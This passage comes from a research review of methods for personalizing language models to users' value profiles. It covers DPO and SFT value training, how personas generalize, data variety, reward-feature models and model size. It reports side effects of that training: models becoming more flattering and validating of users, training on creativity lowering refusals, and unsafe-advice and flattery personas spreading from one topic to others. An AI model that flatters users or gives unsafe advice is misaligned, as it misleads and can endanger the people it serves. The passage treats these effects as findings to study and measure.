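| Llama 3.1 SFT | 3.0% | 33.8% | 4.1% | 38.2% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 2.8% | 25.5% | 4.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo-2 Instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

In models that already had assistant training, naming the value in the system message accounted for most of the increase. Training alone added less than two points, and adding training to the system message raised the rate by 2.6 to 5.9 points. Base models did not follow the system message until they had trained on the value, but then it roughly tripled the rate. Training and a written instruction can therefore reinforce each other, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh also found with their add-ons. The training here was fairly gentle, though, and a smaller β, which lets DPO move the model further from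 its starting point, raised the rate for honesty from 25% to 59% when training and the system message were combined.

Models also expressed values other than the one they were trained on. Those trained on creativity expressed innovation, and those trained on justice expressed fairness. Some of this overlap is probably two names for one thing, since a reader might label the same sentence "just" or "fair".

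The changes in other behaviour are harder to explain that way. On a benchmark of fourteen humanlike behaviours, models became more empathetic and more validating of the user whichever value they had learned. Models trained for humour claimed more often to have a body. On 500 harmful requests, models refused more often after training on empathy, honesty or respect for the law. Training on creativity reduced refusals even more than training on violence or deception did. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

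The effect of creativity may come from the model learning an accompanying feature. Creative responses usually carry out the request, and refusals are rarely creative, so pairs that reward creativity probably also reward compliance. If so, a profile-trained model could become slightly less cautious with users who say they like original ideas, even though they never asked for less caution.

Validation rose for all 15 values, so the increase can't be specific to any one of them. It may come from the preference datasets, which all the training pairs share. Arora and colleagues compared each model with the original, and a comparison with a model trained on random pairs from the same datasets would help show whether selecting for a value added anything. They also report these side effects for models that had both the training and the system message, so the message could have caused some of them.

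### How far one persona spreads

Side effects would be easier to manage if developers could predict them. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower case, the spread of a persona from one topic to others. They used SFT on a single topic, such as medicine, to teach five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters either to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user. They then measured how often the same behaviour appeared on topics such as cooking or home repair.

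They found that the two rates are closely related. If p is the rate on the training topic and q is the rate on a new topic, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of topics, and β is a slope, unrelated to the β in DPO. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the repair rate would rise to about 62%.

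For each of 14 pairs of topics, one line fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). Predicting the results of a model that had not been used to fit the line was harder. The median R² for these predictions was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice, so a developer could rely on the line much more for the flattery persona.

Ordinary training choices, such as the learning rate or the length of training, moved a model along the line without changing the line itself. They reduced the spread to new topics mainly by making the model learn less. For unsafe advice, the choice of which layers to train did change the line. Training only the last three layers gave a flatter line than training only the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference. Flattery appeared on new topics about as often as on the training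 topic, which suggests that a few flattering answers in one part of a dataset could affect a model's answers everywhere.

Mukherjee and colleagues predict how one persona spreads to new topics, the mildest kind of novelty, where the request is new but the profile is known. Their formula doesn't predict how a model will handle a persona it hasn't learned. But researchers could borrow the method by plotting scores on seen profiles against scores on unseen ones for many training runs and fitting a line. A training change would have improved transfer itself if it raised unseen scores above what the line predicts, rather than moving the model along the line by improving both scores together. CoSAlign's SFT stage had a smaller gap between seen and unseen scores than the full method but scored lower on both, which would look like a lower point on much the same line.

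### From one value to many profiles

The three training studies teach a single value, persona or fixed set of values at a time, so they bear only indirectly on profile-trained models. In these experiments every example rewards the same behaviour, and nothing in the training limits it to particular users. Profile training rewards different behaviour under different profiles. The spread that Mukherjee and colleagues measured would be welcome across topics, since Ana wants her family considered in questions about money as well as work, but it would be a fault if it also made Ben's answers dwell on her priorities.

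Profile training could avoid some of the side effects. When the rejected response is one that suits another user, as in the DPO version of Janus, both responses tend to share the habits of the model that wrote them. If Ana's and Ben's answers are equally flattering, comparing them doesn't train the model to flatter more. SFT lacks this protection because it trains the model to reproduce everything in the example response.

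Both methods have trouble with features that accompany one particular value. If answers for people who put security first are usually gentler, gentleness helps distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one, and DPO will reward it. The swapped-profile check can miss this too if the judge also associates gentleness with security.

Researchers could test for this problem by adding fine-tuning to the design used by Ashkinaze and colleagues. They would train one model on profiles where people who put security first always get bulleted lists and everyone else gets ordinary paragraphs, although no profile mentions layout. They would train a second model on the same profiles with layouts assigned at random. Both models would then answer new requests from people who put security first and ask for paragraphs. If the first model's answers gave less weight to security than the second's, the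 first model would have learned the layout in place of part of the value.

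## What do more data, more varied profiles and larger models buy?

A developer whose model handles unseen profiles badly will probably want more training data. That can mean more examples, more distinct profiles, more distinct values or wordings within the profiles, or more examples under each profile. These quantities are linked, since

number of examples = number of distinct profiles × average examples per profile

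but the same number of examples can hide very different training sets. With a budget of 60,000 examples, a developer could use 60,000 profiles with one request each, or 600 profiles with 100 requests each. Even the 60,000 profiles might not vary much, because they could be 100 rewordings of each of 600 sets of values. Ana's wish to keep up the customs she grew up with could be missing from all of them.

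Existing datasets differ greatly in how varied their profiles are. Janus's training set has about 197,000 system messages with one example each. CoSAlign's 122,000 pairs of responses apparently cover at most 320 configs (32 sets of permitted categories in ten templates), or at least 380 pairs per config on average. AlignX is the largest of the three, with 1.3 million examples, but its preferences vary along only 90 dimensions.

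### Tripling the data for Janus

To test the effect of more data, Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Janus on less of it. They kept all 65,653 requests but used one or two system messages per request instead of three. The scores below are plain averages over the five parts of Multifaceted Bench, on the judge's scale from 1 to 5. The paper gives two conflicting sets of scores for the full model, and the last row uses those from its main results.

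| System messages per request | Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66,000 | 4.18 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 4.19 |
| 3 | 197,000 | 4.20 |

Tripling the data raised the average score by less than 0.03. The score rose by 0.02 to 0.05 on four parts of the benchmark and fell by 0.02 on the fifth. Lee and colleagues call the scaling effect "evident", but without repeated training runs, differences this small could be due to chance.

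Variety may matter more than this experiment suggests, because even the smallest set had 66,000 different messages, containing roughly 266,000 value descriptions. If the benefit of variety levels off at 5,000 messages, for example, comparing sets of 66,000 or more would not reveal it. The extra messages also came from the same model, for the same requests and along the same four dimensions, so they may have added many new wordings but few new values.

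The benchmark may also not be sensitive enough to detect an improvement. Janus scores almost as well without a system message, so a version that followed system messages more closely might score only slightly higher. A swapped-profile check on all three versions would be more informative.

With only one message per request in this experiment, the model no longer gets a direct contrast between answers to the same request. This should have hurt performance more, but it had almost no effect. Either the model can learn to use the message without the contrast, or the benchmark doesn't detect the difference.

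The extra responses helped more when Lee and colleagues used them as rejected answers in DPO. This raised the one-message version from 4.14 to 4.24 on the paper's own average, which weights every test item equally, while supervised fine-tuning on all three messages reached only 4.17. DPO can also make answers more appealing in general, so the extra 0.07 doesn't necessarily reflect better use of the profile.

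### Eight messages or 197,000

A better test of variety would keep the number of examples fixed and change only the number of distinct profiles. One comparison in the Janus paper comes close. Lee and colleagues trained a version on default system messages, keeping three examples per request but drawing the messages from a list of eight that other open models use. This version and the full model therefore each had about 197,000 training examples. The default-message version, with each message repeated about 24,600 times, scored 3.87. The full model, whose training data included almost every message only once, scored 4.17.

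The comparison still changes more than variety. The eight default messages contain almost nothing about what a particular user wants, so the first model wasn't trained on real profiles. Its training responses were different too, so we can't tell from this result whether 500 good profiles would have done as well as 197,000.

That would take a series of models like this, all with the same requests and the same source of responses:

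| Distinct profiles | Examples per profile | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| 600 | 100 | 60,000 |
| 6,000 | 10 | 60,000 |
| 60,000 | 1 | 60,000 |

All four models would then answer requests under the same unseen profiles. A second series could keep the number of profiles at 6,000 and vary how many distinct values they contain, using rewordings to reach that total. This would separate the benefit of new values from the benefit of new phrasing.

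In the CompMCTG experiments on topic, sentiment and tense, training CTRL on fewer combinations of these attributes hardly changed its accuracy on seen combinations but lowered it by about 9 points on unseen ones. If value profiles behave similarly, a developer who tested only on familiar profiles could miss the effect of low variety.

### Many people or many choices from each

There is also a theoretical argument for variety, from work on reward models that learn from people's choices between two responses rather than from written profiles. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) ask how well a model's performance on the people who supplied its training data predicts its performance on other people.

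Suppose m people each make n choices. Let L_train be a model's average loss on these choices, and L_all its average loss over the whole population that the people come from. The loss lies between 0 and 1. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L_all − L_train| ≤ (1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is how much the loss varies between choices by the same person, averaged over people. B is how much the average loss varies between people. More choices from each person reduce the effect of W, because the formula divides it by n, but only more people can reduce the effect of B.

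Invented values show how large the difference can be. If W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the bound is:

| People | Choices from each | Total choices | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0426 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.0421 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0062 |

Unlimited data from the same 100 people barely lowers the bound, while spreading the original 10,000 choices over 10,000 people cuts it by 85%. For any fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest with one choice per person.

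A second bound covers the model that training selects. It depends on m and n in the same way, but g also grows with the logarithm of a measure of how many different models training could choose from. A more flexible model therefore needs more people, though not in proportion to its flexibility.

This is an upper limit on the difference between two losses, so the arrangement with the lowest limit won't always have the lowest error. The difference can also be small when a model predicts everyone's choices badly. And a model that learns each person's preferences from choices alone can't learn much about a person from one choice.

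Written profiles largely avoid that last problem, because each example comes with a description of what the person wants. The mathematics only requires that examples come in groups, so all the examples under one profile could count as a group. If they do, the bound favours Janus's one example per profile over a few profiles with many examples each.

But the bound assumes that the training groups are a random sample of the population the model will serve. Profiles written by GPT-4-Turbo are a sample of what that model writes. If it rarely writes profiles like Ana's, training on more of its profiles won't guarantee good answers for her.

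### What the experiments with simulated people add

Barreto and colleagues tested the idea with a *reward-feature model*. It gives a response y to a request x the score

score for person h = w₁φ₁(x,y) + w₂φ₂(x,y) + … + w_dφ_d(x,y)

Everyone shares the features φ, but each person has their own weights w. During training, the model learns the features and weights from many people's choices. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and learns only new weights, which takes far less data.

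The main experiments used simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs, so there were 2^13 = 8,192 possible people. Barreto and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 20 to 100 of them. They then learned the weights for each of 500 other people from 30 choices and tested the model on those people.

Accuracy on new people improved as the number of training people grew. Accuracy on the training people tended to fall, because the model had to fit more sets of preferences at once. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed. Adding more people would have looked harmful to a developer who measured accuracy only on the training people.

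However, the experiment doesn't test the advice to spread a fixed budget over more people. Barreto and colleagues trained for longer when there were more people, so that each person contributed about the same number of choices. With 100 people, the model got five times as much training as with 20.

Another comparison shows that variety alone isn't enough. The researchers took an ordinary reward model, trained on everyone's choices without labels for who made them, and fitted new weights on its features for each test person. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged. The reward-feature model, whose training data did identify which choices came from the same person, reached about 70% with the same ten choices per new person. The Janus experiments show a similar pattern, since profile-specific responses helped more when the model also received the system messages that explained them.

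Accuracy depended heavily on how much data came from the new person, rising from 54.8% after one choice to 70.5% after 10, 76.6% after 30 and 79.0% after 90. A written profile could replace many of those choices if people can describe what they want. Ana can easily write that she wants short answers, but few people would know that they dislike adverbs.

### Six ways to differ

The number of profiles needed may depend on how many ways people differ. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) independently developed much the same model, PReF, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They trained it on PRISM, a collection of preferences from about 1,500 people around the world, and on additional judgments from a language model that simulated the participants.

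With 40 choices from each new user, PReF improved as the number of shared features rose to six, but adding more features helped little. If people's preferences in this dataset differ in about six main ways, a new person's preferences are mostly a new mixture of familiar ones. A few hundred well-chosen profiles might then cover the differences as well as many thousands.

Six features are unlikely to be enough everywhere. In experiments by Barreto and colleagues with 13 independent likes and dislikes, the model needed at least 32 features to stay accurate when people's tastes became more varied. Simulated judgments may also make the PRISM participants look more alike than they are, since the work on persona collapse found that models playing personas tend to cluster.

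A study with real people gives some support to the idea that a method trained on limited variety can still adapt well to new users. Shenfeld and colleagues trained PReF on 84 simulated users, each with two of 14 traits, such as a preference for brief answers or for long ones. They then recruited 28 volunteers and learned each one's weights from 15 choices. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

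So features learned from a handful of simulated traits were useful to people who weren't part of the training. The study doesn't show how much better a more varied training set would have done. Preferences about length or formality are also easier to cover than what someone wants from advice about family and money.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with the system prompts that PRISM participants had each written to describe their ideal assistant. Responses that used these prompts beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF won 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten.

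This is a weak argument against profiles, because the model that received the prompts had no profile training. The scoring may also have favored PReF. It learned from a language model's simulated judgments, and a language model also judged the final responses. It would be fairer to compare PReF with a profile-trained model and have the participants judge the responses.

PReF's predictions improved when the researchers enlarged its training data. They expected more users and more response pairs to each help, but they report only the dataset's overall size, so the contribution of each is unknown. Larger reward models also predicted better, though the difference between model sizes shrank as the data grew.

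### When a larger model helps

In the Janus experiments, changing the base model had a much bigger effect than tripling the data. Lee and colleagues trained three Llama models on the same collection. The last column gives the score of each base model's standard assistant version, where the paper reports one.

| Base model | Score after profile training | Score of standard assistant |
|---|---|---|
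| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.19 | – |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.32 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.34 | 4.17 |

Increasing Llama 2 from 7 to 13 billion parameters added 0.13, about five times the gain from tripling the data. The newer Llama 3 did slightly better than Llama 2 13B with fewer parameters, so size wasn't the only factor.

The score for Llama 2 7B may contain a copying error, because four of its five component scores are identical to those of the Mistral model trained on 66,000 examples. The comparison between Mistral and Llama 3 doesn't depend on the Llama 2 score and also shows a gain of 0.13.

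Much of that gain probably comes from better answers in general. The standard assistant improved by 0.17 between Mistral and Llama 3, slightly more than the profile-trained model. Profile training therefore added about 0.20 on Mistral and 0.17 on Llama 3. The stronger base model raised the score for unseen profiles, but there is no sign that it made profile training more effective.

Research on personalized reward models disagrees about size. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, report a "clear scaling trend". In their task, a model receives a text by some author and two further texts, and has to decide which of the two better matches the author's style. They trained their own models on about 17,200 pairs from 63 authors and tested them on authors who weren't in the training data:

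| Model | Trained for this task | News articles | Emails and essays | New genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 77.6% | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 82.3% | 82.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 86.4% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| PersRM-R1 3B | Yes | 91.8% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| PersRM-R1 7B | Yes | 93.8% | 94.6% | 92.3% |

Among models not trained for the task, larger ones clearly did better. But training improved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 16 to 20 points, more than the 9 to 14 points between the untrained 7B and 32B models. As with PReF, size mattered less once the models had learned the task, and the trained 3B and 7B versions differed by less than 3 points.

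The way Li and colleagues used their data also had a large effect on accuracy. Their 7B model reached 86.1% on news articles after supervised fine-tuning on written explanations of which text matched the author. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for giving the matching text the higher score, raised this to 93.8%. On genres absent from training, such as blogs and chat logs, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 92.3%. Both stages used the same collection of pairs, so the gain from reinforcement learning didn't require new authors.

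The test covers only five unseen authors in the familiar genres and three in the new ones. Some of the training pairs were easy, because a matching text could be the author's own with up to six words replaced by synonyms, and a mismatched text could be off-topic. If the test pairs were like these, a model could get some of them right without recognizing a style.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds, by contrast, that a model's size doesn't determine its accuracy on personalized preferences. No model scores above 76% on that benchmark, while the best models in the style test scored over 94%, so the two tests aren't equally hard. Matching a style largely means comparing texts closely, which larger models may do better. That ability needn't help as much when the model has to work out what a person would prefer.

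In an extreme case from the experiments by Barreto and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw ten choices from a simulated person and predicted the next ones no better than chance, while the 2-billion-parameter reward-feature model was right about 70% of the time. The small model had already learned from other simulated people which features of a text might matter, whereas the large models had to infer them from the ten examples. Preferences about adverbs or vowels are also unlike most of what people ask for.

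Larger models didn't always do better with ordinary written instructions, even though such instructions should suit them better. In the CoSAlign experiments, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored almost the same on unseen safety configs, both before and after training.
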